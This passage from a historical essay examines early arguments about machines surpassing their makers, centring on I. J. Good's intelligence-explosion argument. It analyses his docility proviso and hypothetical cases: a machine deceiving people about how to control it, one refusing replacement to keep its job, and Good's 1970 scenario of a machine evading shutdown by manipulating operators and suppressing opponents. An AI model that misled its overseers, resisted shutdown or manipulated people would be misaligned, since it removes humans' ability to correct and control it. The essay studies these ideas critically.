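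In the 1948 lecture, new descriptions arise only from accidents of that sort. Such accidents were enough for evolution, which had a very long time and an enormous number of organisms to try them on. Von Neumann did not claim that his machines would evolve faster. In his manuscript he asked whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but he left the question open because he did not think "efficient" had a clear enough meaning. "Complication" had no exact definition either. In 1949 he guessed that the minimum level of complication was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

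A critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that the ability to construct anything is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate. That seems right, since bacteria reproduce without being able to build a clock. A machine's ability to copy itself is therefore poor evidence that it can make anything better. The critic also argues that ensuring a universal constructor can construct itself is not trivial, and that von Neumann obscured the difficulty by considering only machines that start out inactive. These objections concern where he put the threshold and how he defined it, and they do not restore the old rule about makers, which living things break whenever they reproduce.

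Von Neumann also gave his constructor a reservoir of finished parts, and in 1949 he acknowledged that taking the parts for granted might leave out the more important half of the problem. A factory needs fuel and a source of parts. So he largely assumed the third of the five conditions, that a machine can test and build as well as think.

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had spoken in the discussion after the Pasadena lecture, suggested how machines might improve without waiting for accidents. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in September 1952, he retold von Neumann's argument and added that such a machine was "inherently capable of learning", so it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment", or change them as the environment changed. He thought man might be the product of such a process, "begotten of simpler robots, back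 to the primordial slime".

Learning is a better source of new descriptions than random error, because a machine that learns can keep what has worked. But McCulloch gave the idea only a sentence, and the rest of his paper is about a different kind of learning. He imagined machines that want to play chess but do not know the rules, and that learn them by playing against opponents who stop whenever a machine makes an illegal move. A machine could learn a good deal about chess this way, but to write the description of a better chess machine, it would also have to learn about machines.

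### Turing's answers to Lovelace

In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written the year before that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". Turing thought she had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but also none that no machine could. He added that the Engine was universal in the sense of his own proof, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed. This argument is sound, but it also implies that if the Engine could never have originated anything, however much storage it had, then no digital computer can.

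He then considered two variants. To the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new", he replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher or follow from well-known general principles. This reply casts doubt on human originality more than it shows that machines can be original, but it is fair to ask critics to apply the same standard to both.

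The other variant was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he had worked out what to expect of them in a hurry and got it wrong. This is weak evidence of originality, since misreading a train timetable can also surprise a person. His stronger point was that people find the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. If that were true, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would already know the best move in every position. Much of mathematics and engineering consists of working out consequences that nobody had seen, and a machine can do that while following its orders exactly.

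Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" still poses a problem, because nobody knows how to order a machine to invent. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann described a result by McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. A full description of inventing would therefore be enough for a machine to invent. But von Neumann doubted that anyone could write such a description even for the ability to see that two figures resemble each other. One can keep listing kinds of triangle, such as those with curved sides, missing sides or only a shaded interior, and it will still be unclear exactly which figures count. He thought the simplest complete description of what the eye and brain do might be a wiring diagram of the brain.

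Turing proposed to avoid this problem by teaching the machine. He estimated that a satisfactory program might need about a thousand million binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would take about fifty years to write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought it would be quicker to write a program that resembled a child's mind, which he hoped was fairly simple, and then educate it. The first version would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He compared the alterations to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he hoped the process would be faster than evolution.

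Pupils can come to know more than their teacher, so the child machine is an answer to the view that a machine can only give out what its maker put in. But people still design the machine, since they think up the alterations and decide which to keep. Turing did expect that a machine would soon help to make up its own programs and would modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

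Turing also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", a term from nuclear physics. A neutron entering a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. A few produce a whole theory in reply to a single idea. He did not know whether a machine could be made to do this, and he described the analogy as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The analogy describes how a mind produces more ideas without any change to the mind itself.

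In a 1951 talk for a BBC radio series, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described a machine that would keep a record of everything it had been told or had done, with indexes for looking up how similar choices had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

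In the talk, Turing did not calculate how long this would take or describe machines designing other machines. He expected machines to overtake people through experience, conversation and long life, advantages that a person could in principle share. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably wrong, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep one's intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". It is not obvious who would pay people to do this.

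### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had a more exact idea of how a machine could go beyond its designer. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts with a comparison to physical power. A workman might control a thousand horsepower while his own body supplied about a tenth of one. Amplifying thought by the same ratio would give a person of ordinary intelligence an IQ of a million. That figure was rhetorical, because IQ ranks people against one another and multiplying it by ten thousand has no clear meaning. Ashby's serious claim was that solving a problem is a matter of selection, and that selection can be amplified.

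He argued that producing possible answers takes no intelligence. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. The molecules in a cubic centimetre of air constantly collide and turn left or right. If the turns are read as binary digits, they encode that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also encode every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones and so becomes "not more but less productive". Turing had made a similar point in his talk, saying that a machine which sooner or later produced every possible statement would be worthless. Swift's professor in Lagado had such a machine, and his pupils selected from what it produced.

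Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select no better than the designer who built the selecting into it. He argued that a person can make a small selection that brings a larger one into action, much as a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker's muscles supply little of the power, but he uses them to release the much greater power in the coal. For example, a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, chooses Green. In information theory, a choice between two possibilities counts as one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits because 50,000 is about 2 to the power of 15.6.

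The arithmetic is correct, but the example depends on the directory. Somebody had already collected 50,000 numbers and put them in alphabetical order, and the secretary relies on that work as the stoker relies on coal. There is no directory of things that nobody has invented, so the machine must get its information from somewhere else. Ashby thought it could do so by trial. According to the editor's introduction to the article, he had argued in 1952 that a chess machine can show more design than its designer put in if it learns from its own games. Its true designer is then its builder together with the environment it learned from.

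In Ashby's 1956 scheme, a designer connects a solving machine to the system that has the problem, such as a national economy, and builds it to stop only when certain conditions hold. His examples were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine keeps sending random changes into the economy until it finds an arrangement that meets the designer's conditions, among a vast number that do not.

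Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. A bystander could set the connections at random, and if the needles did not settle in the middle, the machine changed its own settings until they did. It drew on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would succeed, so the machine itself did the selecting. But it only had to steady four needles, and its bad settings harmed no one, whereas testing settings on an economy would expose people to the effects of each trial.

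### The objection that the search would never end

Ashby expected critics to say that the method could never be useful because random search takes far too long, and he gave nearly half of his article to the problem. If an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or 1 followed by two thousand zeros. Testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine that tested a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which he called practically no change. Speed alone would therefore not have helped Swift's professor, or von Neumann's machines if they had to wait for a lucky error in a long description.

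His main answer was that one can often settle the components separately. When a problem has this structure, the search is much shorter even if the searcher works no faster. A thief who has to guess a whole combination at once will never open a lock with a thousand dials. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs at most a hundred tries for each, or 100,000 in all. At one try a second, he will finish in a little over a day.

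Inventions vary in whether they have this structure. In Anderson's wiper, the right pressure for the spring depends on the rubber, so the two must be chosen together. The handle inside the car, though, can take almost any shape without affecting either. Ashby acknowledged that one can say nothing about problems in general. He believed that social and economic systems often fall into parts that are independent for a time, which would allow a large problem to be broken into smaller ones. But he also wrote that nobody had adequately explored the question.

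Working on a model can also shorten a search. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams located Neptune this way in a few months of calculation, when sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. If small changes in a design have small effects, as they often do, a designer can move steadily towards the best version without testing everything in between. Ashby's example was aircraft, where this holds except at certain critical speeds. Chess is much less regular, because moving a rook by one square can change the whole position, and he considered it a misleading test of a mechanical brain. Past experience also helps, since few problems are wholly new and people usually know some regions where the answer is unlikely to be.

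At best, each test would rule out half of the remaining possibilities. The thousand-component problem would then take about 6,644 tests, the number of halvings needed to reduce 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities to one. Writing the answer down takes the same number of binary digits, and no search by yes-or-no tests can be sure of finding it in fewer steps. But anyone who could devise 6,644 tests that each split the possibilities evenly would already understand the problem very well.

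All these savings depend on knowledge about the problem, and Ashby did not explain how a machine would acquire it when its designers had none. He had shown that the enormous figure was an upper limit on the time, and that the lower limit was small. He claimed only that "the possibility that the method will work is still open." Time's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a report for general readers, repeated the analogy with muscle power, comparing the amplifier to a bulldozer's engine.

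### Wiener on machines that outrun their makers

On 27 December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago that became Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the lecture, he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was a checkers-playing program that IBM had developed.

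The program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces it would gain and how freely its pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for weights that would have fitted the wins better than the losses, then played on with those. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. It played the end game clumsily because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

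The checkers program disproves the simplest form of the old rule, because it played better than its maker, who could not have given it a skill he lacked. But he had chosen the list of factors it weighed, and it could not add to the list. It was also far from being able to program better than he could. Wiener acknowledged that the list was rigid but still thought the program original in its tactics and even in the detail of its strategy. He saw no definite limit to how far machines could rise, from tactics to strategy to judging how much of the past is still relevant, though he expected the human brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least".

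He was more worried about whether people would understand their machines in time. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they can make, but they might need years to work out what it had done in an afternoon, and by then their criticism would be useless. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. Someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

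The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Ashby's three conditions for the economy are open to the same objection. A country with no people would meet all of them, because it would have no unemployed, no crimes of violence and no family with an income below £500 a year.

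Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but he thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Many clever Greek slaves in Rome, he reasoned, must have ended up directing their masters. This comparison is weaker than the one with the monkey's paw, because a slave has wishes of his own and Wiener did not explain why a machine would. In his bottle factory example, the owner is ruined even though the factory has no wishes.

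## I. J. Good's argument, 1959 to 1970

The checkers program that Wiener discussed in Chicago could beat the man who wrote it, but it could not write a better checkers program. A year earlier, I. J. Good had told an audience at IBM what he expected to happen once machines could write better programs. Von Neumann had shown that a machine can build something more complex than itself if it has the right description. He had not explained who would write that description, and Good thought the machine would do it.

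*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, describes how Good came to the subject. After Good took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, the British chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited him to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. He and Turing played chess and talked about intelligent machines. Good was also a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a personal degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in, so he naturally put odds on his speculations.

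Good (1951) first hinted at the argument in a book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, where he suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He did not mention an intelligence explosion, and a machine might program itself badly. But he had already identified the ability that mattered to him, which was improving the machine rather than winning at chess or proving theorems.

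### The lecture at IBM

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, spent most of his lecture on the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed. The connections are partly random, and an experimenter trains the network by strengthening whatever led to a right answer. Good was sympathetic but hard to impress. He remarked that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first of Rosenblatt's contributions on his list was a good name. (Barrat dates IBM's request for Good's opinion of the perceptron to 1960, and the birth of the intelligence explosion to talks that Good gave two years later. Both dates are too late, since Good gave this lecture on 17 December 1958 and IBM issued it the following June.)

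On the last page of text, Good said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he said. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. The important thing would therefore be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

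Good did not explain what "good enough" meant, but an earlier page of the lecture gives some idea. He defined learning as changing one's procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and a system could learn to improve that too, "and so on". Wiener's checkers program learned in the first sense when it adjusted the weights it gave to pieces and mobility. If it had also found a better way of adjusting them, that would have been type II learning. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own method of improvement and so can repeat the process. A machine that designs a better designer is an obvious example, though Good did not connect the two passages.

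He also thought the change would be abrupt. A mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was near a critical size, he argued, and then there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would produce useful results sooner and lengthen the interval, giving people time to adapt. If he was right about the critical size, slow, public progress would be safer than sudden success. However, he had no evidence for a critical size, and the checkers program was already doing something useful with very little machinery.

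### A lizard, a baby and Newton

Good described a route to the explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in 1962 in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. The main problem was therefore to give a machine the inborn intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". He thought one could probably build the equivalent of a baby for many times the expense of the lizard-level machine, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

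The time evolution took is weak evidence of how hard a step will be for engineers. Good himself called evolution wasteful and blind in the IBM lecture. Machines also do not have to gain abilities in the order animals did. Computers could already play draughts, although nobody had built anything like a lizard. It is more plausible that a Newton would cost little extra, because Newton's brain was made of the same material as everyone else's and was presumably not much bigger. But this supports only a machine as good as the best human scientist, and Good's "and better" is only a hope.

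After this, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before. This is a fairly modest definition, since science could meet it by speeding up tenfold and then settling at the new pace.

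The essay also gave the machines a way to act on the world, which Good's other versions mostly leave out. The main machines would design low-grade robots that took orders from people, though the robots' "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. A machine could use these robots to build and test what it designed, as the third of the five conditions requires. It is odd that people would give orders to robots whose thinking was done by a far cleverer machine.

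An editor of the collection objected in brackets at the end that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time, and that human scientists might have an advantage where the clues came from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, on which many able scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. The example is weak, because a likely reason for the lack of progress is that there is nothing to find. The objection itself is stronger, because even a very intelligent machine cannot work out an answer from evidence that nobody has collected.

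### The argument of 1965, step by step

Good gave the argument its final form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Much of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meanings, because he expected the first such machine to be a very large artificial neural network. The argument itself fills one short paragraph. Laid out in full, with the fifth step supplied from the rest of the paper, it runs:

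1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People can build a first ultraintelligent machine.
6. That machine will be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.
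7. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The first step is a definition, so it cannot be false, but it makes the fifth step harder to satisfy. A machine that outdid everyone at mathematics, engineering and medicine but was a poor judge of what people want would not meet the definition. Good had some reason to think that no intellectual activity was beyond a machine. He observed that many chess ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine that follows a routine might look imaginative even to its programmer. Campbell's machines of 1932 needed a human hunch, but on Good's view a hunch may be a routine that the person having it cannot describe. He had shown this at most for chess, where the rules are fixed and the goal is clear.

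The second step is true but incomplete. Designing is partly thinking, but Good's own account of how people would design the first machine included more. They would have to find the right settings for the network by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". If human designers need experiments, a machine designing its successor probably does too. Any step in research that cannot be sped up limits the pace of the whole. If half the time spent on each new machine went on thinking and half on building and testing, a designer that thought infinitely fast would only halve the total. Good could have replied that experiments on an electronic network run at electronic speed, and he expected components to work about a million times as fast as nerve cells. That would help with training the network but not with making the components.

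The third step follows if the first ultraintelligent machine is better at design than the people who designed it, taken together. It ought then to be able to design something better than the best they could do, which is the machine itself. This is a good argument, and it needs no theory of intelligence. But Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", and no single man was going to design it. He expected that it would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". A machine could be better than each of those people and still be worse than all of them together, with their years of trial and error. Enough machines would close the gap, though somebody would have to pay for them. Good had pointed out in 1962 that machines could communicate so closely that they would act as one, an advantage over committees, whose members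 have to talk.

### From better machines to an explosion

The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and takes a year to design the second, which scores 150. What happens next depends on how the difficulty of design changes as the machines improve.

- If each gain is half the one before, the later machines score 175, 187.5 and so on, and none ever reaches 200.
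- If every machine is half as good again as the last, and each design takes a year, the scores run 150, 225, 338, and pass 5,700 after ten years.
- If every machine is half as good again as the last, but each design also takes half as long again, ability rises by a steady 50 points a year.

In all three cases every machine designs a better one, as the third step requires, but only the second is an explosion in the usual sense. Which case applies depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much better each machine is at finding them, and what resources each attempt requires. Good did not address these points. He wrote of the machines that would come after the first, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His modesty was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took up the argument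 decades later, recast it as a question of how fast intelligence grows when a mind uses its intelligence to produce more, and he called this an open problem.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good himself had also wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of nerve cells, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organisation, as a firm or a country can be too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer. For instance, much larger heads would make people top-heavy, which would not be a problem for a machine. His doubt was still reasonable, but when he wrote "unquestionably" in 1965, he did not allow for it.

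If "explosion" has the modest meaning it has in the 1962 note, the fourth step is much easier to defend. Even in the first of the three cases, science might advance far faster, because the first machine is already better than any scientist and its successors are nearly twice as good as it is. Machines would also leave human intelligence far behind, as Good wrote, since by definition the first machine has done that before it designs anything.

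Good seems to have missed a consequence of this. In his conclusions he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". But a machine that surpassed everyone at every kind of thinking would already be a better inventor than any person, whether or not it ever designed a successor. The explosion matters because the first machine might cost a fortune and work on one problem at a time, which would leave a great deal for people to invent. In 1962 Good had wanted his machine to design a successor that was "far more economical". Cheap successors would take over the remaining work, so a lower price may matter more than greater intelligence in making human invention unnecessary.

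### "Need" and "docile"

Good made a different claim about people in each of the three versions. In 1959 he said they would no longer need to work, in 1962 that human scientists might have to take a back seat, and in 1965 that people would need to invent nothing more. The 1965 claim is the narrowest. Barrat's paraphrase, that machines would meet all of man's needs after the explosion, is closer to the 1959 lecture. Good also considered worse outcomes in 1965. He listed "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant", among the ethical problems, and in the same sentence asked whether one should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete.

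Good's proviso is that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that people who quote the paragraph almost always omit this, and he first quotes it that way himself, with an ellipsis in its place. The omission turns a conditional statement into a prediction of leisure. Good gave no argument that the condition would hold.

Good's wording also requires the machine itself to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring them to know already. They would have to trust its answer, but a machine that wanted to escape control would have every reason to mislead them. Advice from a docile machine would be useful mainly for keeping it docile, while advice from any other machine would be worthless, and people might not be able to tell which kind of advice they had been given. In 1959 Good had made the builders responsible for giving the machines the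 right aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the first machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it.

The proviso also covers only the first machine, but the argument depends on a long series of them. Each would be cleverer than its designer, so even a docile machine might not know how to control its successor, as happened with Campbell's F-2. If every new machine had a 99 per cent chance of being as docile as the last, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred successive machines would all be docile would be only about 37 per cent. The chances might not be independent, since a machine that found a reliable method could pass it on, but a faster explosion would leave people less time to check.

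In 1982, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good suggested leaving even more to the machine. He observed that philosophers had not come close to solving their problems in 2,500 years, and asked whether people had to solve them before designing an ethical machine. One approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and have it solve them. This has the same weakness as the proviso, because people could not rely on the machine's answers about ethics unless it already had decent ethics.

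### Bowden's objection and the machine that wanted to keep its job

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, and human reproduction does not produce minds that intelligent.

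This answers Bowden if the doubling is right, but Good gave no calculation for it. A page or so later he joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, citing an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a human one. If no whales are ultraintelligent, tripling the number of cells is not enough, and what matters is how they are arranged. Doubling the budget buys more parts but not necessarily a better arrangement. The reply also does not settle Bowden's point about cost, since a machine that was expensive to run would still leave work for human inventors.

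Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He had raised the same difficulty in 1962, when he suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he proposed that it could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". A machine that refused to be replaced might still accept upgrades, and after enough of them it would effectively be a different machine. Bernal had imagined people changing in the same way, one artificial part at a time.

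Good's reply explains how the intelligence explosion could still happen, but it makes his proviso that the machine be docile harder to meet. A machine that refuses an order so that it can keep its job is acting on its own interests and is not docile, yet Good's solution is to let it acquire more equipment. It is also unclear whether the machine would accept the offer. If it cared about remaining what it was, it might dislike improving beyond recognition as much as being replaced. If it cared only about its position, the extra equipment would make it better able to defend that position against its owners.

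### What the machine would be worth

Because an ultraintelligent machine would be expensive, Good tried to estimate its value. His unit was the keynes, the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which a writer named Carter had estimated at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good wrote that the machine would by definition be worth far more than one keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He suggested a megakeynes, or a million keynes, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, to build it.

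The chance of success at which the spending breaks even is the cost divided by the prize:

£100 million ÷ £100,000 million million = 10⁻³ keynes ÷ 10⁶ keynes = 10⁻⁹

A millikeynes is therefore worth spending if it has one chance in a thousand million of producing the machine. The online transcription of the paper gives Good's own figure as "108", with a note to check the superscript, so at least part of the exponent has been lost. If he printed 10⁻⁸, his figure was ten times the break-even probability, but the transcription is not enough to confirm that he did.

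A calculation like this can justify nearly anything, because a large enough benefit outweighs any odds against it. It would also favour a rival project with one chance in a hundred million, and nobody can tell such small chances apart. Good reckoned that simulating a whole man, at ten dollars for each artificial nerve cell, might take a hundred billion dollars. A millikeynes was about 280 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time, less than a three-hundredth of that, and he thought even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

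Uncertainty about whether the machine would do good or harm weakens the case for building it more than the small chance of success does. Suppose that the machine, if built, has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value falls to a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises to five in a thousand million, which hardly changes the decision. At 50 per cent the expected value is zero, and no chance of success would justify spending anything. Below 50 per cent the expected value is negative, so a higher chance of success makes the project a worse investment. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the machine will be docile, the one quantity Good did not estimate.

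The same arithmetic strongly supports spending on safeguards. If somebody is going to build the machine anyway, a millikeynes spent on making it safe pays for itself by raising the chance of a good outcome by one part in two thousand million.

The unit also relies on the assumption that people would listen to the machine. Keynes was valuable because governments took some of his advice, and a machine that reasoned better than he did would be worth little if everyone ignored it. Good had recognized this in 1962, when he wrote that the machines' political and economic suggestions would be effective if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

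### A forecast for the twentieth century

Good gave dates in all four publications. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected them alongside those of other scientists in a study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk.

| Published | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if people build one within a century |
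| 1962 | Machines that take on the hardest problems of science | 1978, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion | More probably than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The century ended without such a machine. There were early signs that Good's forecast would fail, because his central date moved about fifteen years later in the eleven years between his first forecast and his last. The failure shows that he badly misjudged the fifth step, but it does not refute his 1965 argument, which is about what follows if somebody builds such a machine.

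Good reasoned mainly from components. The human cortex has about five billion nerve cells by his count, and electronic parts would soon be much faster than cells, so he concluded that a large enough collection of cheap parts should match a brain. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain (quoted by Muehlhauser). Shannon compared the problem of machines that get smarter than people to a bridge "a long way in the future", which people might never have to cross.

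Good answered that if the network starts with random connections and learns which ones are useful, nobody needs to know the wiring in advance. He had told IBM that randomness "may solve some problems of design by simply evading them". Barrat says Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. But in the 1960s no one could say how large the network would have to be or how much experience it would need to learn from. Good's cost estimates included the network's parts but not its training.

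Good was optimistic even by the standards of his colleagues, though he was not alone. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42 per cent expected them to take more than fifty. Those scientists were forecasting only machines of ordinary ability, which Good had called uneconomical in his reply to Bowden. He stated his odds more carefully than most, and in 1962 he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the best hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

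### Safeguards by 1980

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. He also proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he argued that the effects of such a machine would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them, even if the chance of having one soon was small. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his own forecast.

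Good no longer counted on the machine to explain how to control it. Some people had suggested standing ready to switch off its power, and he described how that could fail. In his scenario, the machine recommends its own operators, advises paying them well, and picks older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. It can do most of this without weapons or hands because people follow its recommendations, which have been good so far, and the more useful it is, the more readily they follow them.

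The story assumes that the machine has some reason to stay switched on. Wiener had compared machines to slaves without explaining why a machine would have wishes, and Good had offered an explanation in 1962. He pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, whether or not it feels anything. Even without resentment, a machine that pursues a goal in this sense will tend to keep itself running if it can work out that it cannot reach the goal when switched off. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machines' "motivation", "just as we should with politicians".

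Good also considered a world in which machines had taken over and people had died out. The machines' society might be complex and interesting, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting, and it would be "only a zombie world". He gave that world a value of zero, which he thought better than many past human societies, where a few people lived in luxury and most in misery. The machines would presumably keep inventing, in the sense of producing new devices, but no one would be left to want them.

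Good had once been hopeful about the politics. In 1962 he imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference by satellite and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine. He thought this could lead to world government, and he wanted the United Nations to control the result. His 1970 paper still mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international co-operation.

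By 1998 Good thought that international competition would make it impossible for people to prevent machines from taking over. He said so, and called people lemmings, in a third-person biography that the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled that the 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He explained that he had written this during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

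Good chose his probabilities with care, and in this short note he used the cautious word "suspects". He gave no new argument that machines would be hostile. He did not withdraw the intelligence explosion, and his prediction that the machines will take over suggests that he still believed in something like it, but he had lost confidence in the proviso. Garrett had written in 1926 that no industrial country could stop building engines while its rivals kept building them, and Good now expected the same of ultraintelligent machines. A government that waited until it knew how to control one would risk being overtaken by a rival that built one sooner.

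## Programs built to discover and invent, 1956 to 2009

Good's argument was about a machine that nobody knew how to build. But by his IBM lecture in 1958, a program had already improved on one small piece of famous mathematics, and over the next fifty years researchers built others that designed circuits and ran experiments on yeast. Although none was close to ultraintelligent, these programs are the first real evidence on whether a machine can invent, provided we account for how much of the work people had done beforehand.

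### The Logic Theorist

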